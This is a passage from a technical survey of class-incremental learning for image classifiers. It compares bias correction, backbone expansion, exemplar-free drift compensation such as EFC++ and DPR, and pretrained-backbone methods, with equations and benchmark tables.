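Distillation does little about this when its softmax covers only the old classes, as in both Castro's and Wu's methods. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so old-class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same distillation loss as −1, −2 and −3. But a new class with a score of 0.5 ranks below the best old class in the first case and above it in the second. In Wu and colleagues' test with five steps of 20 classes, adding distillation to plain replay raised final accuracy only from 39.8 to 40.3 percent.

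The bias-correction layer BiC leaves old-class scores unchanged and replaces each new-class score $z_k$ with $\alpha z_k + \beta$, using the same two numbers for all new classes. The learner estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after the main training, on a small balanced set of images held out from that training. It needs held-out images because the network fits the few exemplars it trains on so closely that they no longer represent their class well. But holding out exemplars leaves fewer for training the backbone. Final accuracy fell from 56.7 percent with a tenth of the exemplars held out to 51.2 percent with four tenths held out.

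BiC improved relative to Castro and colleagues' method as the number of exemplars per class fell. On ImageNet, after the second step of 100 classes, BiC's top-5 accuracy was 92.5 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for the other method. After all 1,000 classes, BiC had 73.2 percent and the other method had 52.0 percent. Wu and colleagues read the figures for the other method off a published graph. The correction seems to help much more with the slow decline than with the early drop.

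Weight alignment needs no held-out images. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, a 2019 paper on this method, starts from the observation that new classes end up with longer weight vectors. After training, the learner rescales them:

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{new}}}\, w_k \quad \text{for each new class } k$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the average lengths of the two groups of vectors. If these are 1.0 and 1.6, a new-class score of 4 becomes 2.5. On CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20, alignment raised final accuracy by 7.5 points without distillation and by more than 16 with it. This makes sense, because distillation preserves the order among the old classes and alignment then makes their scores comparable with the new ones.

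The ratio becomes unreliable when few classes arrive at once. With a single new class, alignment gives its vector exactly the average length of the old vectors, even if a different length would suit the class better. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) therefore applies only part of the correction in some steps, using a factor that ranges from no rescaling to full alignment.

*Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2019) removes the effect of the weight vectors' lengths during training instead. Its method, LUCIR, scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the class's weight vector and the image's features, so neither long vectors nor offsets can favour a class. It also penalises changes in the direction of the features and enforces a margin between old and new classes. The paper reports more than 6 percent fewer errors on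 CIFAR-100 and more than 13 percent fewer on ImageNet over ten steps. But equal lengths don't prevent all bias, because training can still turn the weight vectors in directions that favour the new classes. In Kim and Han's test, LUCIR's head was still far less accurate than its features allowed.

Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026), in *SPARS*, object that such corrections compensate for bias at the output without removing its causes. This is true of BiC and weight alignment by design, since both leave the backbone unchanged. Even a perfect correction would not recover the accuracy lost because of the backbone.

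### A new backbone for every step

*DER* (2021) goes after the features themselves. At each step it freezes the existing backbones, adds a new one, and joins all their outputs into one long feature vector:

$$f(x) = [f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots, f_t(x)]$$

The new backbone and the main head train together on the new images and the exemplars. A second, temporary head receives only the new backbone's features and classifies each image as one of the new classes or as a single "old" category covering all earlier classes. This pushes the new backbone to learn what separates new classes from old ones. The learner then retrains the main head on balanced data.

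DER is only partly end-to-end in Castro and colleagues' sense, because it never changes the old backbones. So its success is evidence that new classes need new features, but not that a learner has to revise old features.

Relying on exemplars is still a weakness, because a new backbone can use a shortcut such as colour, as in the earlier fruit example, and only the few stored images of old classes penalise it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning*, found that DER's backbones learned fairly similar features, with an average CKA of about 0.35 between them. Their method, TagFex, trains an extra network without labels to match two altered versions of the same image. This network picks up features that classification alone wouldn't require, and the new backbone learns from them. With TagFex, the average CKA fell to about 0.2.

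The table shows final accuracy in percent, with 2,000 exemplars for the 100-class datasets and 20,000 for ImageNet-1000. The table has no BiC result for ImageNet-1000.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ten steps of 10 | CIFAR-100, 50 base classes, then steps of 10 | ImageNet-100, ten steps of 10 | ImageNet-1000, ten steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 49.5 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 40.5 |
| BiC | 50.8 | 43.8 | 42.4 | – |
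| DER | 64.4 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 58.8 |
| TagFex | 68.2 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| TagFex, pruned | 67.3 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 60.1 |

Kim and Han's jointly trained network of the same type reached 70.8 percent on ImageNet-1000, roughly 9 points above TagFex, although the training set-ups differ.

This approach needs more memory and computation with every step. With 20 steps on ImageNet-100, DER ends with 223 million parameters, compared with 11 million for a single backbone. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points out that every branch also has to run for every prediction. In the first column of the table, pruning cut TagFex's average size over the sequence from 61.6 to 11.6 million parameters and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

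In *Grow, Assess, Compress*, Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues (2026) present GRACE, a method that keeps a new backbone only when the current one is nearly full, judged by how many directions in feature space it uses. Otherwise, GRACE merges the two by distillation. With 50 base classes and 25 steps of 2 classes each, GRACE ended with 58.1 percent accuracy and 3.2 million parameters, while DER ended with 59.0 percent and 12.0 million.

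### Thirty images per class in endoscopy

The benchmark in *EndoCIL* tests replay on four endoscopy datasets, each with 9 to 16 classes learned in four or five steps. All networks started from random weights. The table gives final accuracy in percent. The three replay methods stored 30 images per class.

| Method | Hyper-Kvasir | Gastrovision | Kvasir-Capsule | Capsule Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
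| Joint training | 88.1 | 71.8 | 98.8 | 77.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.4 | 30.2 | 43.8 | 19.7 |
| Distillation without exemplars | 36.4 | 29.5 | 24.7 | 39.0 |
| iCaRL | 73.7 | 56.4 | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| DER | 75.0 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 49.9 |
| EndoCIL | 78.1 | 61.2 | 84.9 | 57.9 |

EndoCIL closed 66 to 81 percent of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. Much of its advantage over iCaRL on Hyper-Kvasir came from a loss that adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training images to that class's score. The added term accounts for the class imbalance during training, so the network's weights don't have to, and it is left out at test time. This change alone raised final accuracy only from 73.7 to 75.4 percent, but it cut forgetting from 24.0 to 13.5 points.

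Thirty stored images could be more than a third of the training data for the smallest classes, because the researchers excluded classes with fewer than 100 images and used 80 percent of the remaining images for training. They also removed the very large class of normal images from both capsule datasets to save computation, although normal images are most of what a doctor sees. With 30, 40 and 50 stored images per class, iCaRL scored 73.7, 77.7 and 74.0 percent on Hyper-Kvasir. This suggests that chance alone can move a result by several points, so small differences between methods mean little here.

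### Comparisons at equal memory

Giving every method 2,000 exemplars is unfair if one of them also stores twenty backbones. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) is named after a comparison on CIFAR-100, where one small ResNet-32 backbone needs as much memory as 603 images. The paper proposes a compromise, MEMO, which shares the early layers, adds only late layers at each step, and uses the memory it saves to store more exemplars.

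Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues set DER's total memory as the limit for every method and filled whatever memory a method's backbones didn't need with extra exemplars. The table shows final accuracy in percent after 20 steps of 5 classes each, before and after this adjustment.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 2,000 exemplars | CIFAR-100, equal memory | ImageNet-100, 2,000 exemplars | ImageNet-100, equal memory |
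|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 37.3 | 60.8 | 36.3 | 55.0 |
| iCaRL | 45.3 | 61.4 | 44.5 | 59.9 |
| MEMO | 54.0 | 62.1 | 56.0 | 60.6 |
| DER | 56.9 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GRACE | 57.4 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 68.8 |

On CIFAR-100, plain replay went from almost 20 points behind DER to 4 points ahead of it. *Class-Incremental Learning: A Survey* (2023) found a similar result on the same split, where iCaRL had the best average accuracy once all methods used equal memory. DER stayed 4 points ahead of plain replay with ten steps of 10 classes each, where it stores only half as many backbones.

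On ImageNet-100, DER kept a lead of almost 10 points over plain replay. Part of the difference is due to the larger images, because one ResNet-18 backbone takes up only as much memory as 297 of them. That figure assumes uncompressed images. A learner that stored them as JPEG files could keep many more exemplars in the same memory, which might shift the result towards replay.

The extra memory on CIFAR-100 is also very large, at 13,466 images, or 27 percent of the training set. It can hold every image of the first 26 classes, so in the early steps plain replay is practically joint training.

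### Privacy, memory size and the source of the gain

A hospital that isn't legally allowed to keep its patients' images can't use replay, however good these trade-offs are. Aldaajani and colleagues list privacy and regulation first among the problems of replay, before memory and computation. Storing fewer images reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since even one exemplar per class is a retained record of a patient.

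When storing examples is allowed, accuracy still depends heavily on how many are stored. In Castro and colleagues' experiments with 10 classes added at each step, going from 50 to 100 exemplars per class raised average accuracy from 62.7 to 68.5 percent. That gain is about as large as the gap between many published methods, so their ranking at one memory size may not hold at another.

Stored exemplars, rather than end-to-end training, account for most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning. With 2,000 exemplars and ten steps on CIFAR-100, Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 8.9 percent for fine-tuning, 40.1 for plain replay, 48.6 for iCaRL and 60.5 for DER. All four train a backbone at every step, so the 31-point gain from fine-tuning to plain replay comes from adding exemplars. Plain replay and DER store the same number of images, so DER's further 20-point gain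 comes from how it trains, from its extra backbones, or from both.

None of these comparisons includes a frozen backbone whose head trains on the same exemplars, the control needed to settle the question. Kim and Han's frozen network, which beat every replay method except DER, was similar to this control, but it had 500 base classes and no exemplars. The case for continued training should be stronger with only 10 base classes.

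## The case for training the whole network without stored examples

A backbone trained on only 10 classes has poor features for the next 90, so freezing it lowers accuracy on those classes. Replay can help, but only where keeping old images is allowed. Some researchers therefore keep training the whole network and protect the old classes by controlling feature drift. Most recent methods both limit the drift during training and estimate it afterwards, so that they can move the stored prototypes to match.

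### Two early methods and what they leave out

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, makes it expensive to change weights that strongly affect the network's predictions. If $\theta^*$ holds the weights after the previous step, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(\theta - \theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, an average of products of the gradients of the log-probabilities. A full $F$ has one entry for every pair of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, that would be about $10^{14}$ numbers, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. It then treats each weight separately and misses cases where changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

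Learning without forgetting (LwF) puts no direct limit on the weights. It asks the new network to imitate the old one's outputs $h_{t-1}(x)$ on the new images:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(h_t(x), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}(h_{t-1}(x), h_t(x))$$

On CIFAR-100, split into ten steps of 10 classes, Magistri and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 31.2 percent for EWC, 32.8 percent for LwF and 47.5 percent for their own method, EFC++. Van de Ven and colleagues, using a different network, measured only 8.24 percent for EWC. Neither EWC nor LwF gives the head any data on old classes to compare with the new ones, and both still let the features drift.

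In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) tested how much of LwF's loss of accuracy comes from drift. They trained a ResNet-18 with LwF on the same ten steps and classified images by the nearest prototype. With its original stored prototypes, the network did much worse on the first classes than a jointly trained one. Most of that gap closed when the researchers recomputed the prototypes from the old images, which a learner without stored examples couldn't do. The network still separated the old classes fairly well, but the stored prototypes no longer matched their features.

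### What the empirical feature matrix measures

Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, apply EWC's idea to features instead of weights. Their method, EFC, is the predecessor of EFC++. It starts from how the log-probability of class $y$ responds to a small movement of the features:

$$g_y = \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial f} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

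This is the feature gradient of the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The empirical feature matrix combines these vectors over all classes and averages over the images $x$ of the current step:

$$E = \operatorname{mean}_x \sum_y p_y\, g_y g_y^\top$$

For a drift $\delta$, $\delta^\top E\,\delta$ estimates how much the predicted probabilities change. To second order, it is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the drift. The paper omits the factor of two, which makes no practical difference because the penalty's strength is adjustable. With 512 features, $E$ has about 262,000 entries regardless of the backbone's size, so it doesn't need to be reduced to a diagonal.

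The matrix is zero in any direction that changes all class scores by the same amount, because such changes don't affect the softmax output. With $K$ classes, its rank is therefore at most $K-1$. After the first 10 classes, the rank is at most 9 out of a possible 512.

Magistri and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the features. Noise in the important directions lowered accuracy on classes from all three steps learned so far, while noise in the other directions had no effect. The lack of effect in the other directions follows from the algebra, so the test confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether penalising drift in the important directions prevents forgetting.

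The training loss for the backbone in EFC++ is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}^{\text{new}} + \operatorname{mean}_x\; \delta(x)^\top(\lambda E_{t-1} + \eta I)\,\delta(x), \qquad \delta(x) = f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}^{\text{new}}$ is cross-entropy over the new classes only and $E_{t-1}$ is the matrix from the end of the previous step. Magistri and colleagues use $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The $\eta$ term adds a small cost for drift in every direction, which keeps the features in the region where the approximation holds.

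Suppose there are two features and two old classes, with head weights $w_A = (1, 1)$ and $w_B = (-1, 1)$. An image has features (0.5, 1). Its matrix is

$$E = p_A p_B\,(w_A - w_B)(w_A - w_B)^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.79&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows two drifts of length 1.

| | Before | Drift (−1, 0) | Drift (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Score of A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
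| Score of B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Penalty in EFC++ | – | 7.96 | 0.10 |

The first drift changes the label from A to B. The second raises both scores equally, so the label stays the same, and its penalty is about one eightieth as large. Feature distillation penalises movement equally in all directions, so it would give both drifts the same penalty.

Magistri and colleagues tested the choice of penalty by replacing the one in EFC++ with alternatives, tuning the strength of each and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The table shows the results in percent on CIFAR-100, learned in ten steps of 10 classes each. The first column is the accuracy on each step's classes right after the network learned them, averaged over the steps.

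| What the penalty restricts | Accuracy when just learned | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important weights, as in EWC | 84.3 | 67.3 | 23.7 |
| Outputs, as in LwF | 70.7 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| All feature directions equally | 51.8 | 12.7 | 40.4 |
| Important feature directions | 62.7 | 16.2 | 47.5 |

With the weight penalty, the network learned new classes very well but then forgot most of them. It did worse here than EWC alone, perhaps because the features moved so far that the outdated prototypes made the head less accurate. The selective feature penalty allowed 3.6 points more forgetting than the uniform one but raised accuracy on newly learned classes by 10.9 points.

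### One step of EFC++

When new classes arrive, EFC++ goes through four stages:

1. It trains the backbone and a head for the new classes with the loss above.
2. It moves the prototypes of the old classes to account for the drift.
3. It freezes the backbone and retrains the head on all classes so far. For the new classes, it uses the features of real images. For each old class $c$, it draws artificial features from a normal distribution with the updated prototype as its mean and the covariance that the learner stored when the class arrived. All classes appear equally often.
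4. It computes the prototypes and covariances of the new classes, and a new matrix $E_t$.

The prototype update uses the fact that the learner can pass each new image through both the old and the new backbone, and so knows exactly how far that image moved. It moves each old prototype $\mu_c$ by a weighted average of these movements:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \mu_c + \frac{\sum_i v_i\,\delta(x_i)}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(f_{t-1}(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top E_{t-1}\,(f_{t-1}(x_i)-\mu_c)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

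A new image gets a large weight $v_i$ if the old head's predictions for it are nearly the same as for the prototype. For example, if the old network classifies buses as trucks, the truck prototype moves mostly with the bus images.

The third stage, prototype rebalancing, gives the head balanced data without storing any images. It takes about a fifth as long as training the backbone.

EFC++ avoids storing images, but it doesn't save much memory when the images are small. A hundred covariance matrices of 512 by 512 entries take up about 100 MB, as much as 34,000 uncompressed CIFAR images, or two thirds of the training set. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would halve this, and Magistri and colleagues report that approximate covariances reduce it further with little loss of accuracy. The main reason to use EFC++ on small images is therefore privacy. The same matrices take up less memory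 than 700 full-size photographs.

### Why the first version left its prototypes out of date

EFC used the same matrix but trained the backbone and the full head together, on batches that mixed new images with artificial features of old classes. It generated these features from prototypes computed with the old backbone. As the backbone changed during the step, the true class means moved further from the prototypes. EFC updated the prototypes only after the step, so the head kept training on outdated features.

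The joint training also caused extra drift. Part of EFC's loss compared new images with all the old classes, and its gradient pushed the features along the directions that the matrix was supposed to protect. This push on the backbone was strongest early in the sequence and weakened as new images made up less of each batch, falling from half in step 2 to a third in step 3. Magistri and colleagues found that classes from the first steps drifted about twice as far in the important directions under EFC as under EFC++, and that EFC forgot those classes faster.

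Separating the two kinds of training raised final accuracy from 43.6 to 47.5 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 47.4 to 53.9 percent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both in ten equal steps. With 50 base classes, where the features move less, the gain on CIFAR-100 was only 1.3 points. On the full ImageNet with 500 base classes, EFC++ was 0.4 points worse than EFC.

### Other ways to track the drift

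EFC++ updates its prototypes on the assumption that an old class moves by the same distance as similar new images. Gomez-Villa and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the feature space stretches or rotates. Suppose training doubles every feature. New images at (1, 0) move to (2, 0), a shift of 1. An old prototype at (3, 0) should move to (6, 0), but adding the observed shift puts it at (4, 0).

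Their method, LDC, instead learns a map from old features to new ones. After each step, it fits a map $P$ on the new images by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert P(f_{t-1}(x_i)) - f_t(x_i)\rVert^2$$

and applies it to the old prototypes. In the example, the map would learn to double its input and put the prototype in the right place. LDC doesn't need labels to fit the map, so it can also use unlabelled images.

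He, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction*, compute a linear map directly instead of training it. If the rows of $X_{\text{old}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$ hold the features of the new images before and after the step, then

$$P = (X_{\text{old}}^\top X_{\text{old}} + \epsilon I)^{-1} X_{\text{old}}^\top X_{\text{new}}$$

A single map may transform the features of dogs and planes too similarly, so DPCR follows it with a separate projection for each class, onto the directions that the class's features occupied before the step. This seems to assume that the class occupies roughly the same directions afterwards. DPCR then builds a ridge-regression head from class sums and second moments, much as ACIL does with a frozen backbone. Unlike ACIL, whose sums are exact, DPCR has to estimate how its sums changed.

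ADC, from 2024, addresses a different weakness: the new images may look nothing like the old classes. It alters new images until the old backbone places them close to an old prototype, then uses them as stand-ins to measure how that region of feature space moved. AdaGauss, also from 2024, updates the covariances along with the means. If all features double, a class's variances quadruple, so a classifier using the old covariance would assume far too narrow a spread.

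All these methods fit their correction after the backbone has finished training. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, train it alongside the backbone. Their method, BiCyc, learns a map $A$ from old features to new ones and a map $D$ in the opposite direction:

$$L_{\text{bi}} = \lVert D(f_t) - f_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert A(f_{t-1}) - \overline{f_t}\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \lVert A(D(f_t)) - \overline{f_t}\rVert^2 + \lVert D(A(f_{t-1})) - f_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

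The bar marks $f_t$ as a fixed target in that term. Only the first term of $L_{\text{bi}}$ restricts the backbone, and it allows any change that $D$ can reverse. The cycle loss $L_{\text{cyc}}$ discourages maps that merge two directions into one, because no return map could separate them again. After the main training, BiCyc briefly fine-tunes $A$ and uses it to move the old means and covariances.

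The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Xu and Krawczyk's comparison, in percent.

| Method | How it tracks old classes | Ten steps of 10 | Twenty steps of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFC | Weighted average of shifts | 43.5 | 32.4 |
| ADC | Shifts of altered new images | 46.5 | 35.1 |
| LDC | Learned map for the means | 45.4 | 35.5 |
| AdaGauss | Learned map for means and covariances | 46.8 | 37.9 |
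| DPCR | Computed map with a projection per class | 50.2 | 39.8 |
| BiCyc | Two maps trained with the backbone | 50.6 | 41.5 |

These methods also differ in how they train the backbone and in the head they use, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the tracking. Xu and Krawczyk's ablation of BiCyc, which they built on AdaGauss, is better evidence. AdaGauss alone scored 46.8 percent with ten steps. Adding only the cycle loss raised this to 47.8, adding only $L_{\text{bi}}$ raised it to 49.4, and adding both raised it to 50.6.

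Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that a linear map worked best, but in BiCyc, replacing the small neural networks with linear maps lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with ten steps and 4.2 with twenty. These results don't necessarily conflict, because BiCyc's map $D$ also determines how freely the backbone can change, and a linear $D$ is more restrictive. The linear maps also had about 4,000 parameters, compared with about 264,000 for the networks, and Xu and Krawczyk didn't run a control of equal size.

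More elaborate maps don't always give better accuracy, either. EFC++ isn't in the table, but Magistri and colleagues compared it with DPCR using DPCR's own code. DPCR was slightly better on CIFAR-100 in ten steps (50.2 against 49.5 percent), but EFC++ was clearly better on Tiny ImageNet (38.7 against 35.2). Reproducing results is also a problem. Xu and Krawczyk list LDC's published accuracy on ImageNet-100 as 51.4 percent, but they got only 41.7 when they ran its public code.

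### Preserving decisions between old classes

Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, propose a simpler penalty. Their method, decision-preserving regularization (DPR), tries to keep the score differences between all pairs of old classes unchanged. For $K$ old classes, the sum over all pairs reduces to a single term:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}\big((w_i - w_j)^\top\delta\big)^2 = \lVert W_c\,\delta\rVert^2$$

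Each row of $W_c$ is an old class's weight vector minus the mean of all the old weight vectors. DPR penalises drift equally in all directions in which $W_c$ is not zero, and much more weakly in the remaining directions.

These are the same directions that the empirical feature matrix protects. If the network gave every old class the same probability, $E$ would equal $W_c^\top W_c / K$. DPR therefore gets the important directions from the head's weights, without passing any images through the network. In the earlier example, it would also restrict (1, 0) and leave (0, 1) almost free.

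After training the backbone, DPR computes an affine map $f \mapsto Af + b$ on the new images and moves each old class's mean to $A\mu_c + b$ and its covariance to $A\Sigma_c A^\top$. In directions where the new images provide little information, it pulls the map towards the identity. It then retrains the head on artificial and real features, as EFC++ does.

Zhu and colleagues don't compare DPR with EFC++. The next table puts the final accuracies from the two papers side by side, in percent.

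| Dataset | EFC++, ten steps | DPR, ten steps | EFC++, twenty steps | DPR, twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 33.7 | 41.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.5 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 53.9 | 58.9 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 44.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 36.2 |

DPR is ahead of EFC++ on the three smaller datasets and behind on the largest. Some of the difference may come from the training set-up, since EFC++ gained 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-100 when Magistri and colleagues ran it in DPCR's code. Zhu and colleagues' headline result is a lead of more than 6 points over BiCyc on ImageNet-Subset. This is less certain because their BiCyc figures are identical to the ones Xu and Krawczyk report for ImageNet-100, which may be a different selection of 100 classes.

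The ablations support protecting the directions that the head uses. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, protecting the same number of random directions instead lowered final accuracy from 51.0 to 46.4 percent. Weighting the important directions by their effect on the scores gave 51.0 percent, and penalising them all equally made almost no difference.

One comparison found only a small advantage for selective penalties over uniform ones. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues replaced DPR's penalty with a uniform one of various strengths, for a single step at a time. The best uniform penalty reached 50.87 percent, averaged over old and new classes, and DPR reached 51.06. Magistri and colleagues had found a 7-point difference between uniform and selective penalties, but they used each penalty for the whole sequence. Their difference may be larger because small advantages add up over the steps, or because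 they tested a weaker version of the uniform penalty.

### How much the estimation errors cost

All these methods estimate the drift of old classes from images of new ones, and each estimate starts from the previous one. By the end of a ten-step sequence, a prototype from the first step has gone through nine corrections. If each correction stretched it 5 percent too far in the same direction, the errors would compound to 55 percent. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, so only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost.

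Magistri and colleagues measured how much accuracy EFC++ loses to errors in its estimated class statistics by replacing the estimates with the true statistics, computed from the old images. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and steps | Prototypes never updated | EFC++ updates | True means | True means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
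| CIFAR-100, 20 | 31.7 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 | 36.2 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 | 29.0 | 32.6 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 10 | 53.0 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 20 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, 10 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, 20 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The updates always helped, but they achieved only between a sixth and a half of the gain that true means would have brought. The remaining gap was larger with twenty steps than with ten on all four datasets, and on ImageNet-Subset it grew from 2.2 to 8.8 points. This would be consistent with errors accumulating, although with twenty steps each estimate is also based on only half as many new classes.

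Errors in the means matter much more than errors in the covariances, at least for a linear head like the one in EFC++. Covariance errors probably matter more in methods such as AdaGauss and BiCyc, which use the covariances directly to classify images. Better tracking reduces the error. After ten steps on CIFAR-100, BiCyc's prototypes were closer to the true class means than those of LDC or AdaGauss. In DPR, updating the means and covariances raised final accuracy from 47.0 to 51.3 percent, a larger gain than EFC++ gets from its updates.

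Xu and Krawczyk (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that even if every prototype is in the right place, artificial features drawn around it mostly fall near the centre of the class, so they do little to help the head learn where its boundary with a new class should be. The paper proposes creating some of these features between the old prototype and the nearest features of new classes, on the old class's side of the boundary.

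It also proves that the probability a head trained this way gives to old classes approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The theorem assumes far fewer artificial features per old class than real ones per new class. EFC++ draws all classes equally often when it retrains the head, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Even perfect tracking would leave a large gap to joint training, which reached 71.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and 69.8 percent on ImageNet-1K. Replacing the estimated means and covariances in EFC++ with the true ones closed only 8 to 25 percent of that gap, depending on the dataset and the number of steps. Gomez-Villa and colleagues recovered much more of the lost accuracy by correcting prototypes, but they looked only at classes from the first few steps, in a network trained with LwF. Features drift further under LwF than under EFC++, so there is more drift to correct.

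Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the features. The penalty slows the learning of new classes, and the backbone never trains on old and new classes together. Giving the network a harder task can produce more useful features at each step. *PASS++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats every rotated version of a class as a separate class. Recognising rotations encourages the network to learn about shape and texture as well as the few details that separate the current classes. EFC++ uses this technique in its first step on CIFAR-100, so its 47.5 percent includes any benefit from rotation in that step.

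## The case for starting from a model pretrained on outside data

A network trained on only 10 or 50 classes must either keep changing its features or work with poor ones. Supporters of pretraining argue that a network trained on millions of outside images already separates most of the classes it will have to learn later, so it can learn them without changing its features much, which limits forgetting.

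The network is usually ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and passes them through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different patches, and a small network that processes each patch separately. The output is 768 features. Most of the experiments below start from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs in 21,000 classes.

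Even methods designed to start from random weights score much higher when they start from a pretrained model. Wang, Zhou and Ye (2025), in *Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning*, gave several replay methods a pretrained ViT-B/16 and 20 exemplars per class. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps of 10 classes, iCaRL ended at 73.9 percent accuracy, DER at 77.9 and TagFex at 89.3. The same methods had scored 49.5, 64.4 and 68.2 from random weights. The transformer is much larger than the networks used in those earlier results, so outside data may not explain the whole gain.

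### Leaving the backbone unchanged

SimpleCIL applies nearest class mean to pretrained features. It measures closeness by cosine similarity and trains no weights at any point.

SimpleCIL's final accuracy, like ACIL's, doesn't depend on how the classes are divided into steps. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The test used ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. SimpleCIL ended at 74.55 percent both with ten equal steps and with half the classes in the first step. EFC++, which starts from random weights, scored almost 15 points lower on CIFAR-100 with a cold start than with a warm one.

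SimpleCIL's average incremental accuracy was 81.1 percent when the classes were split into equal steps and 76.9 percent when the first step was large. A large first step leaves out the easy early measurements.

TAP also keeps CLIP frozen but has a better head. It mixes a separate covariance for each class, as in FeCAM, with a shared one, as in SLDA, because a covariance estimated from a few images is noisy. It also uses the class names. CLIP's text encoder turns phrases containing each name into vectors, and TAP combines the image's similarity to these vectors with the score from the class statistics.

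On ImageNet-R in ten steps, separate covariances alone gave a final accuracy of 71.2 percent. Mixing in the shared covariance raised this to 81.3 percent, and adding the class names raised it to 82.9. The complete method reached 83.1 percent, compared with 79.2 to 80.8 for three recent methods that adapt CLIP as classes arrive. This suggests that many methods leave useful information in frozen features unused. Adaptation may still help, since nobody tested TAP's head on the adapted features.

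*On the Power of Statistics in Class-Incremental Learning with Pretrained Models* (2026) similarly reports that, with a frozen pretrained backbone, simple statistics for each class recovered a substantial part of the accuracy of joint training on a range of benchmarks.

RanPAC expands the features with a fixed random projection and computes its head in closed form, much as ACIL does. In Wang, Zhou and Ye's comparison, RanPAC also adapts the backbone on the first step, so its lead over SimpleCIL comes from both a better head and better features.

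### Adapting only on the first step

First-step adaptation, which many papers call first-session adaptation, usually relies on adapters. An adapter is a small network that runs alongside part of a transformer block and adds its output to the block's own:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \text{MLP}(h) + W_{\text{up}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

MLP is the block's small network. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces 768 numbers to, for example, 16, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them back to 768. That takes about 25,000 new weights, while the block itself has about 7 million. The procedure is:

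1. Insert the adapters, and train them with a temporary head on the first step's classes. The pretrained weights stay fixed.
2. Discard the temporary head and freeze the adapters.
3. Build a closed-form or class-mean head on the adapted features, and extend it whenever new classes arrive.

Adaptation can also damage general features that later classes need. APER therefore builds its head on the features of both the original and the adapted network. *A Simple Efficiency Incremental Learning Framework via Vision-Language Model with Nonlinear Multi-Adapters* (2026) does the same with CLIP.

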